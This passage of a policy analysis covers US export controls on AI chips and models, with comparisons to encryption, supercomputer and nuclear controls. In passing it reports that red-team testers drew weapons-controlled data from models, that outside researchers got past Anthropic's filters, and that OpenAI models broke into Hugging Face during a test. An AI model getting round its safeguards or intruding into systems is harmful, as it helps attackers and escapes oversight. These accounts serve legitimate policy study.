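The model's answer certainly reaches Lisbon. Suppose the programmer asks for the design of a missile's guidance system instead, and the model produces a good one. The law defines controlled technical information by its content, so it shouldn't matter whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes this argument and describes tests by the Law Reform Institute. With help from an expert on the ITAR, the institute asked models from four American developers plain questions about several categories of weapons. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category. The result shows that the legal problem exists, but the testers didn't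 build anything to check whether the information was right, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous the problem is.

On this theory the developer is the exporter, since it decides who gets access and what the model refuses to answer. Civil liability for export violations doesn't depend on fault, so a developer might be responsible even if a user tricked the model. The exemption for published information would cover many answers. But a model can combine scattered facts into something no one has published, and a reply to one person isn't publication.

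Complying would be very hard. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export for a South African in Texas, and be illegal to give to a Russian in Moscow. Users can lie about their nationality and location, and experts can take hours to classify a single document. The article therefore proposes strict rules for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones elsewhere, taking into account what foreign models can already do.

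Controlling particular answers would have been a more natural use of export law than the June letter. It would also have been much narrower, because the government would have had no reason to stop a model from helping a Portuguese shop with its accounts. Lutnick named the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

### The case for and against controlling models

The legal difficulties don't settle whether a government should have this power. Loveless gives the basic argument for it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, that export controls have always covered intangible technology and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist for. The usual reply is that software is too easy to copy. The R Street Institute, for example, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. But a closed model has such a chokepoint,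 because it runs on servers its developer controls, and Anthropic turned off both models worldwide within hours. The R Street argument is much stronger for open models.

Hoefer separates two tests that a government might apply. The first is whether a model lets an adversary do something it couldn't do with what is already available. The second is only whether the model has a dangerous ability. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the Amazon finding fails the first test, because weaker models could do the same things. It might still pass the second, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model that Anthropic calls better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards kept that ability from the public.

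Much therefore depends on whether a small failure in the safeguards is evidence of larger ones. Anthropic says it isn't. It had deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it says the Amazon researchers got past the filters only for requests of this kind, without reaching the model's dangerous abilities. It also concedes that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so an official could reasonably worry about the next failure. But Anthropic says that a rule allowing a recall after any failure would stop nearly every new model from every company.

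Foreign competition makes the first test harder to apply each month. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment in July of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated attack on a company network, which took 32 steps to gain full control, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have got less out of them. In July, then, the US could still deny adversaries some capabilities, but only the most advanced ones.

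Hoefer suspects that agencies will drift towards the second test because it is easier to run. Comparing one model with everything else in the world takes expertise and constant work, whereas an official can find some sensitive ability in nearly any frontier model.

Anthropic and its critics agree on more than the June dispute suggests. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing finds unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic complains that Lutnick acted without published criteria or evidence the company could examine.

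### What has happened since

The June letters did not change the published regulations. The Atlantic Council objects that the terms for lifting the controls were settled privately, which leaves the next developer without guidance. But every developer now knows that the government can take a model off the market in an evening. The law firm article *Mondaq's License To Model* describes the framework for early government access under order 14409 as "voluntary" and backed by the threat of export controls.

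The change affected OpenAI first. On 26 June, the day of the second letter, it announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. It called this a short-term step towards a wider release. According to Thomas and colleagues, critics objected that officials were choosing which companies counted as trusted without explaining how. OpenAI agreed to the limits without receiving a letter, and no similar letter to another developer has become public.

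In early August officials previewed the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that it exempted open-weight models for the time being, though officials were considering including them. The White House didn't plan to publish the finished version, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. 4E091 has the same gap, but the gap is harder to defend in a framework about early testing, because the government could test an open model before its developer posts the weights and can do little about the model afterwards.

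Several bills in Congress bear on this, but none had become law by late November. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, House members introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). It would explicitly give officials the power that Lutnick had to draw from two provisions written for other purposes.

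The Remote Access Security Act might give the government less power over models than it seems to. Mayer Brown describes it as covering remote access to anything subject to the EAR, but Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a power over remote access to equipment. If the narrower description is right, the Act would cover renting a chip but not asking a chatbot a question.

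Other bills concern chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would give Congress 30 days' notice of certain chip licences for China and a chance to block them. Senators have also proposed amending the annual defence bill to ban exports of some of the most powerful chips. Congress hopes to pass that bill before the end of the year, but the House version has no comparable provision.

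Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who signed the June letter to Lutnick, is working on a different approach with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act, whose outline Trahan revised on 19 November, would set minimum federal safety standards for powerful models and let states enforce their own laws if those are at least as strict. Under such a law, developers could read the rules before releasing a model.

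## Do these rules treat AI as a weapon?

US law doesn't classify AI as a weapon. The export controls borrow some methods from weapons law, most obviously the list of arms-embargoed countries, but they also let Chinese companies buy chips and rent computing on terms that nobody would offer for missiles. The comparison to weapons best fits how some officials talk, particularly in Congress, where members want to review chip sales the way they review sales of fighter jets. People who say that the United States treats AI as a weapon can mean its legal status, the methods used to control it, or the way officials talk about it, and they often use evidence for one to support another.

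### What the Munitions List covers

Whether an item is on the US Munitions List depends more on its design than its use. eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* includes flamethrowers that reach 20 metres and guidance systems "specially designed" for missiles, but not general-purpose AI chips. An army can use an H100 to plan air strikes, but Nvidia designed it for any customer who needs a lot of computing. The list does cover custom chips with functions designed for a weapon, and drone control systems that let a swarm coordinate its targeting. The State Department therefore already controls some AI that manufacturers build into weapons as a weapon itself.

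An AI chip remains a dual-use item, not a weapon, even when it is exported under an arms licence. For example, if a foreign army buys a missile system that comes with a rack of H100s, the seller can include the rack in its State Department application, under a paragraph for Commerce-controlled goods "used in or with defense articles".

U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) goes further than any other current bill in treating chip sales like arms sales, but it would still regulate the chips as dual-use goods. It identifies them by their Commerce list numbers and would amend the Export Control Reform Act, the dual-use statute.

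The legal category matters in practice. Since 1990, a US law enacted after the killings around Tiananmen Square has barred Munitions List exports to China unless the president waives the ban. If the H200 had been on the list, Trump would have needed a waiver to let Nvidia sell it there. Instead, BIS changed its licensing policy with one rule.

Congress has put a commercial product under weapons export rules before, in 1998, when it applied the same rules to commercial communications satellites as to missiles after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the change says he regrets it because foreign manufacturers began selling "ITAR-free" satellites with no American parts. He opposes the chip bills now before Congress, so he has a reason to stress the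 harm, but Congress did later let the president remove most of these satellites from the weapons rules.

### Encryption, a munition until 1996

Encryption is the closest precedent for putting software on the list. It scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies. By the 1990s banks and web browsers needed it too, but the State Department still classed strong encryption software as a munition.

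Officials compromised by letting companies export weak encryption. From 1992, programs with 40-bit keys could get export approval quickly. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and an attacker with enough computers can try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, did this to a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser, using about 120 workstations and a couple of larger machines for eight days. Netscape's American customers got 128-bit keys, which nobody can break that way.

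The list also restricted what individuals could publish. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and in 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him it was a munition and he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, in Bernstein v. United States. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in April 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. That December she struck down the licensing system as applied to Bernstein's work, partly because it set no firm deadline for decisions and gave applicants no prompt way to challenge them in court.

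President Clinton had already ordered the transfer of civilian encryption to the Commerce list in November 1996, and the Commerce Department took over at the end of the year. Little changed at first. A company could export 56-bit software only if it promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. Clinton's order also allowed officials to refuse an export even if foreign companies sold a comparable product, which is normally a good argument for dropping a control.

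Patel found the Commerce rules unconstitutional as well, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed with her by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that more of its judges could hear the case. In January 2000, before they heard it, the Commerce Department dropped most of the restrictions. The case therefore left no binding precedent on whether the government may license the export of code. People often credit Bernstein with ending the controls, but business pressure and foreign competition probably did at least as much.

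The government went on controlling encryption much as before after moving it to the Commerce list, so the chips' place on that list is weaker evidence than it seems that the rules don't treat AI as a weapon. But the encryption controls were failing because anyone could copy software. Supporters of the encryption program PGP exported it legally by printing its source code in a book, which volunteers abroad scanned back in. Open-weight AI models are just as easy to copy, and BIS exempted them from its 2025 control on weights. Chips such as the H100 are hardware and can't be copied this way.

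Bernstein's free-speech argument may also be weaker for model weights than it was for Snuffle. Programmers read and discuss source code, but weights are billions of numbers that hardly anyone can interpret.

### Methods borrowed from arms control

Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, is the best evidence that the United States uses weapons-control methods on AI chips. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney explains in *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) that the State Department identifies these countries in Federal Register notices, and that the embargo is a general policy of refusing them weapons, military equipment and military services. The law firm counts 22 countries under the November rule and says the embargo covers AI chips because they could aid military services. That seems to go too far, because the embargo applies to military items and BIS only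 borrows its list of countries for the chip rules.

The legal ground for the chip licence requirement is "regional stability", as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes in discussing the five countries that BIS added in November. On this ground, BIS considers whether an export could upset the military balance in a region. The reason is military, but it doesn't depend on the chip being a weapon.

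Presumptions of denial are weaker evidence. In December 2020, BIS used one against SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to keep the most advanced chipmaking technology from "supporting China's military modernization efforts", as Steinfeld recounts in *Chips, China and Choke Points*. But he also describes a presumption of denial for almost anything that would help Huawei develop 5G phone networks, which few people would call weapons. Military end-use grounds come closer to treating AI as a weapon, since they concern how armies and spies would use an item. Lutnick relied partly on one for his June 2026 letter on Anthropic's models, though the letter applied to far more than armies and spies.

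The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days' notice of chip licences, a method taken directly from arms sales. Congress could block a sale by enacting a joint resolution, and Senate procedures from a 1976 arms export law would let members force a vote. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill so that Congress would oversee chip sales "just as it does with arms sales", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025).

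Congress's power to block a sale is limited because the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The delay and publicity might matter more. The bill as introduced would also have cancelled existing licences and frozen new ones until officials had sent Congress a strategy. Although its supporters in Congress want to treat chips like arms, the bill doesn't use the arms-embargo list. It applies to six countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

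The bill is now close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the necessary leaders to agree to put it in the annual defence bill, along with two other chip bills. She reports that it aims to keep chips of Blackwell quality from China for at least 18 months. The president could presumably still let Nvidia sell H200s, subject to the new review.

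Today's rules look much less like weapons rules when compared with what happens to an actual munition:

| | Munitions List item for China | AI chips for Chinese companies, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The law bars the export unless the president waives the ban | BIS presumes denial, but decides case by case on the H200 and similar chips |
| Small amounts | Also barred | Renting up to 12 million TPP from a foreign data centre needs no licence |
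| Civilian use | No general exemption | Product recommendations don't count towards the renting limit |
| Money for the US government | None | 25% import duty on H200s passing through the United States |

BIS defends the exemption for recommender systems by saying they "do not pose the same national security threat". That is sensible, but it means BIS is judging what a customer does with the chip rather than treating the chip as dangerous in itself.

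The 25% charge doesn't show that the chips aren't weapons, since governments also sell weapons for money and influence. The United States sells fighter jets to allies partly to keep them as allies, but it doesn't sell them to countries under its own arms embargo. BIS follows that embargo when a Chinese buyer wants something from the 600 series, the military items on the Commerce list, and refuses the application, whereas it considers applications for the H200.

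### The supercomputer precedent

Export controls on supercomputers are probably a better model for the chip rules than controls on missiles or encryption. Weapons designers used supercomputers to help design nuclear weapons, and the United States controlled the machines for decades as dual-use goods, with performance limits and lists of countries.

In the 1990s the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a predecessor of TPP. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. In the tier that included China, Russia, India and Israel, military buyers needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers for those above 7,000. That year the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded through the defence bill, requiring exporters to notify the government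 before selling these countries computers above 2,000 MTOPS, and presidents to wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before raising that limit. Congress is about to use the defence bill again in response to the Megaspeed scandal.

Ordinary computers soon passed it. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop machine from 1999, scored above 2,000, and Apple made a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer while a narrator claimed that the government had classified it as a weapon. It hadn't, but the joke worked because the rule was plainly out of date. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the limit for military buyers in that tier five times in less than three years:

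| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The last limit is 95 times the first. If computers had doubled in speed every 18 months, they would have become about 18 times faster over the same period, so officials raised the limit faster than that pace required. Manufacturers had begun selling ordinary servers with many processors, and buyers could link cheap machines together. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, concluded that the control system was ineffective, and gave linked machines as one of the main reasons.

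BIS seems to have learned from the problem of linked machines, which it addresses with a density test and by counting connected data centres as one. It has been less willing to raise its performance limit. The upper tier has stood at 4,800 since 2022, while Nvidia's B200 now scores about 36,000. In January 2026, however, BIS in effect added a second threshold by making chips below 21,000 eligible for case-by-case review.

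The US government's reluctance to raise the limit makes sense given its purpose. In the 1990s, officials mainly wanted to keep powerful computers out of weapons laboratories, and the limit stopped serving that purpose once those laboratories could buy equally powerful machines in a shop. The AI limits are also meant to keep China's computing behind America's, so the widening gap between the best chips and the limit is partly intended. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 2022 controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime, which fits that purpose better than arms control does.

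The 1990s rules treated civilian buyers more leniently than military ones, giving a Chinese university a higher limit on computing power than a Chinese weapons laboratory. Since 2022 the chip thresholds have been the same for both.

### Controls as bargaining tools

The Trump administration has repeatedly traded AI chips for other things, which officials would be slow to do if they thought of the chips as weapons. When it reversed its ban on the H20 in July 2025, people who favour a hard line on China saw the move as a concession before trade talks, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Lutnick also gave a commercial reason, telling CNBC that he wanted to "sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials were angry enough to tell developers not to buy the chip.

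A few months later, the two governments bargained openly over export controls. In late September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October China widened its export controls on rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, each government suspended its measure for a year.

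Governments have bargained over weapons before. The United States and the Soviet Union did so for decades, but they were agreeing to limit their own arsenals, and neither offered to sell the other missiles.

Jon Finer, a former Biden official, told a House hearing in January 2026 that using security controls as leverage in trade talks could damage their credibility, according to New Kerala's *US Lawmakers*. His point is that other countries have less reason to copy a control if Washington might drop it for a better deal on goods such as soybeans. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) faults both Biden and Trump for seeing advanced chips as a prize to withhold or bargain with, and argues that allies such as the Netherlands and Japan can't plan around a policy that keeps changing.

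### How officials describe the threat

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out a theory of how an ordinary issue becomes a security issue, a process called securitisation. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as a state or a way of life, and claims that the danger justifies measures outside normal politics, such as secrecy or suspending the usual rules. This attempt, called a securitising move, succeeds if the relevant audience accepts the claim strongly enough that emergency measures would seem legitimate, even if nobody ends up taking them.

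The theory deliberately leaves aside whether a threat is real. A government can securitise something harmless or fail to securitise something deadly. The scholars who developed the theory generally prefer desecuritisation, which means moving issues back into ordinary politics, where people can argue about costs.

American officials have made this attempt with AI chips. In September 2022, weeks before the first chip rules, Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan said in a speech quoted by Steinfeld that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" that would, over time, "degrade" adversaries' "battlefield capabilities". This description comes close to treating the controls themselves as weapons. Mast told the January hearing that AI dominance "can decide who sees first, who decides first, and who strikes first", and compared chip sales with sales of missiles and fighter jets. When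 his committee approved the bill, he called the chips "the cutting edge of warfare", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). His talk of who strikes first is about survival, as the theory requires.

BIS itself uses milder language. In the November rule, it refers to activities that "could threaten" national security and calls its limit on rented computing "a logical extension of existing controls".

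It is also hard to say whether the measures were exceptional. According to Steinfeld, BIS can issue rules without first asking for public comment, add companies to the Entity List without notice, and hear appeals against its own licence refusals. These powers would look like emergency government in most areas of American regulation, but export control has worked roughly this way for decades, since long before AI became a concern. Buzan and his colleagues argue that if a threat persists, the emergency response becomes an institution and officials no longer have to justify it each time. Their examples include defence in every country and dikes in the Netherlands. Officials got exceptional powers over AI chips by classifying them as a matter for BIS, and did not have to ask for those powers.

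The November rule added to these powers. WilmerHale notes that it contains a new "is informed" provision, which BIS can use by notifying individual companies or by amending its regulations. The clearest emergency measure so far was the June letter to Anthropic, which Lutnick withdrew after House members and security experts objected.

On chips, the answer depends on the audience. Mast's committee approved his bill almost unanimously, and congressional leaders have now agreed to attach it to a defence bill that passes every year. The White House long resisted. Lawfare reports that the White House's AI adviser criticised the bill and that the administration had adopted the theory that America gains more from selling chips to China, and collecting the 25%, than from leaving the market to Chinese manufacturers. That position closely fits the definition of desecuritisation. Trump still opposes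 selling China the Blackwell chips, though, so even he treats the best chips as a security matter.

### Can anyone separate civilian from military AI in China?

Securitisation theory can't be used to judge whether Mast is right. That depends largely on an argument about how China is organised. Since the mid-2010s, China's government has promoted "military-civil fusion". According to Steinfeld, the State Department in Trump's first term defined this as "the elimination of barriers" between civilian research and business and the military and its suppliers. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in that term, told the January hearing that there is no "civilian use in one compartment and military use in another".

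The argument holds even if most Chinese AI is civilian. An AI chip can switch between civilian and military work in minutes, Chinese law obliges companies and citizens to help the intelligence services when asked, and American inspectors don't have free access to Chinese data centres. A buyer's promise to use chips only for civilian work is therefore unreliable, even if sincere, and the only reliable rule is to refuse sales based on who the buyer is. This explains why the controls apply to companies based on where they are headquartered, wherever they operate. The argument also fits the case of Chang Guang, the satellite company that reportedly needed only 16 chips.

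If Pottinger is right, the present rules, which rely on Nvidia's certificates and exempt shopping recommendations, are much too loose. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would be stricter. Officials would have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not support or enable" China's military, intelligence or surveillance, directly or indirectly, and explain how the licence conditions deal with military-civil fusion. On Pottinger's view, nobody could honestly certify that for any large Chinese company, so the licence requirement would amount to a ban.

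Paul Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy in China, makes the best case on the other side in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*. He calls military-civil fusion vague and says every country wants its army to benefit from civilian technology. The leading American AI companies work openly with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. China's leading AI companies are private, and the vast majority of Chinese AI applications are civilian. DeepSeek had 139 engineers and researchers when it released its R1 model, and Triolo sees no evidence that the company works directly for the government.

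Triolo also argued that no military had yet gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model. That argument is weaker now. The Pentagon fought Anthropic in court over two restrictions on the military's use of Claude, so American commanders evidently expect a great deal from such models, and Chinese commanders presumably do too.

Triolo's better argument is that once officials call a technology a security imperative, they have little reason to limit controls to the parts that matter to armies. Sullivan promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies, but Triolo says the controls came to cover whole supply chains. His example is the October 2022 rules, which treated 16- and 14-nanometre logic chips as advanced when the leading factories had already moved on to 7 and 5.

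US agencies can take conflicting positions on the same Chinese company. The Pentagon has asserted that Alibaba and Tencent are associated with the Chinese military, though it took down an updated version of its list of such companies in February 2026 after pressure from the White House. By May, the Commerce Department had cleared both companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

Triolo also argues that the chip controls have led China to retaliate. He cites Beijing's decision in April 2025 to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and their magnets, though the timing suggests this was more a response to the new tariffs Trump had announced two days earlier. The wider Chinese controls that October fit his account better, because they came ten days after the Affiliates Rule. Triolo writes that every American missile guidance system contains rare-earth magnets and expects Beijing never to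 license them for military use. If so, the chip controls, which were meant to keep American parts out of Chinese weapons, have helped to cut off the supply of Chinese magnets to American weapons makers.

Showing that nearly all use is civilian doesn't answer the security concern if a few dozen diverted chips are enough for a spy satellite. But the fusion argument alone doesn't justify singling out AI chips, since it applies equally to machine tools, aircraft engines and many other things America sells to China. The case for treating AI chips differently has to rest on how much they would add to China's military power beyond what it can already buy or make. BIS gave reasons of this kind in 2022, and the decision that an 18-month-old chip is safe to sell in a way rests on the same test.

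Better monitoring would narrow the dispute only a little. The Chip Security Act, one of the two other bills in the defence package, would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced chips abroad or to monitor the inventory. Nvidia has already announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must run software that can show where its processors are, Eastland reports. These measures should make smuggling harder, but they won't show whether a chip that is where it should be is ranking products for shoppers or analysing satellite photographs.

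## Is AI computing comparable to nuclear material?

Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, so governments have tracked it around the world for decades. People who want stricter controls on AI chips often say the chips need the same treatment. Their case is good for training frontier models, which takes scarce equipment that officials can count, but much weaker for finished models, which are files that anyone who has them can copy.

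### Amodei and Huang

In January 2026, a few days after BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such sales "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). TechRadar reported that he added it was like bragging that Boeing had made the casings. He was mocking people who argue that America wins if Chinese AI runs on American chips.

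Taken literally, the comparison fails. A nuclear weapon is ready to use when it arrives, whereas a chip needs a data centre, electricity, engineers and often months of work before it produces anything dangerous. China already has hundreds of nuclear weapons and a large AI industry of its own. Beijing has also kept out most of the H200s that Washington licensed, which a government seeking a bomb would not do. Amodei was probably exaggerating to argue that the United States was giving away a lead.

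Jensen Huang rejected the comparison in an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called it "lunacy" and, when Patel likened computing power to enriched uranium, "a lousy analogy". He mainly argued that China already has enough chips. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos, the model whose hacking ability worried Patel, on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power that is abundant in China. He added that Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, since they have plenty of electricity. To prevent misuse, he wanted American and Chinese researchers to talk and agree on what not to do with AI.

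Patel replied that by some estimates China has about a tenth of America's computing power, so American companies develop AI with dangerous abilities first and have time to warn everyone else. He added that a million copies of an AI hacker are more dangerous than a thousand, so computing power matters after training too. Huang never really addressed the second point. Later in the interview he said the United States had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that China has all it needs.

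Huang and Amodei both had money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Huang treats whatever is good for Nvidia as good for America. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips. Amodei was taking some risk, though, because Nvidia has invested more than $10 billion in Anthropic.

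### Treating chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) develops the comparison in much more detail. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has backed a military drone company. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which sold services to AI developers and the Pentagon. Both businesses stood to gain if the government came to see AI as a military matter.

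They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium" because, they argue, the amount of computing power largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of uranium or plutonium influences the size of a nuclear explosion. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests.

Under the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues, anyone selling a high-end chip would apply for a licence that names the buyer. Trusted companies could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, monitor them through tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use, and confirm that owners had scrapped their old chips. The chips could also check their own location by timing signals from known landmarks, and shut down in the wrong country. They expect the location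 check to be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which would distinguish Malaysia from China, but probably not Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen.

The plan is mainly meant to stop terrorists and small pariah states, whereas American chip controls mainly target China. Hendrycks and colleagues would like China to guard its own chips as well. They compare this to the 1990s, when the United States helped Russia secure uranium left over from the Soviet Union. They also think American companies could not plausibly protect their models from the best foreign spies without crippling themselves. Even so, their example of smuggling is a shipment diverted from Singapore to China, so they seem to want the existing controls enforced too.

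Hendrycks and colleagues propose a different approach to rivalry between the great powers, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither side dared to launch its nuclear missiles because the other would fire back. If one country came close to building an AI that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training run, then openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Knowing this, no government would seek an AI monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists.

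One weakness in Hendrycks and colleagues' account of sabotage is that a government won't be deterred if it mistakes an attack for a software bug. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which they count as useful cover for an attacker, whereas nobody can mistake a nuclear strike for an accident. Their theory also makes American policy look risky. They write that superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI, yet the chip controls are partly meant to keep China behind. If they are right, successful controls give China a reason to attack American data centres.

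### Comparing the two materials

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few countries can enrich it | A few companies design and make the best ones |
| Detection | Radioactive, though shielding can hide it | Give off no telltale signal, but a very large data centre is hard to hide |
| Substitutes | Plutonium, which governments also control | Older chips in larger numbers, Chinese chips, better algorithms |
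| Civilian value | Fuel for power stations, at a lower grade than a bomb needs | Useful in almost every industry, at the same grade armies use |
| Obsolescence | Lasts for hundreds of millions of years | Falls behind within a few years |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium | A trained model copies like any other file |
| Route to harm | The explosion kills people directly | Someone has to train or obtain a model, then use it successfully against a target |

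AI computing most resembles nuclear material in its scarcity, and even some critics of the comparison accept this point. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, agree that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs that few can produce. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* likens training a model to enriching uranium. In that analogy, chips correspond to centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuges seem a better match for chips than uranium does, because neither is used up in making its product and each can keep working for years.

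AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. It argues that chips don't qualify because of smuggling, Chinese competition and better algorithms. This is a good reason not to expect chip controls to last as long as nuclear ones have, but they may still be useful in the meantime. The article grants that export controls can give a country time before its competitors catch up.

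*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards can detect radioactive material but not chips. This is less of a problem than it may seem, because nuclear inspectors depend heavily on records, seals and measurements, which could work for chips too. Inspectors need these methods because highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive and shielding can hide it from many detectors. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates that inspecting the most advanced chips would cost less than ten times as much as the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and perhaps no more.

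Small clusters would be harder to find. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily spot undeclared data centres, which is true of a site that draws hundreds of megawatts. BIS's limit on rented computing is equivalent to about 95 servers, each with eight H100s. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, these servers would draw about 1 megawatt, and a satellite would have trouble distinguishing the building from an ordinary warehouse.

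A bigger difference is that uranium comes in grades. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. They overstate how sharp the line between civilian and military uranium is, because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, as the long dispute over Iran's programme shows. But chips have no such line, since the same H100 can be used to design a drug or a nerve agent. BIS can't ask for a civilian grade of chip, so it limits how many a customer may use and asks what they are for.

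Quantity also matters differently for uranium and chips. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb, and having even one bomb of an old design puts a country in a very different position from having none. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no such threshold, since more and better chips add ability gradually, though it allows that a superintelligent system might create one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that to happen, so much of the disagreement over the uranium comparison is about whether superintelligence is coming soon.

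Chip controls can tolerate some smuggling in a way that nuclear controls can't, because chips become obsolete. A smuggled H100 is worth less each year, since Nvidia releases a better chip every year. Stolen uranium stays dangerous for longer than any government will last, so a single leak is a permanent problem. Obsolescence also means that chip controls need constant updating, as the supercomputer limits did in the 1990s.

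The comparison fails most clearly after training. If someone steals a model's weights, or the developer publishes them, everybody can have the model, whereas someone who steals a bomb has only that bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that use the comparison, notes that even supporters of controlling chips see no direct nuclear parallel to this. The developer's safeguards offer little protection, because anyone who has the weights can remove those safeguards with cheap additional training.

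### The cyber tests of 2026

The best evidence that AI models themselves have become weapon-like comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, December 2025) reported that models succeeded at about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from under 9% in 2023. AISI then estimated that the length of some cyber tasks a model could do alone was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next models improved much faster than that, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

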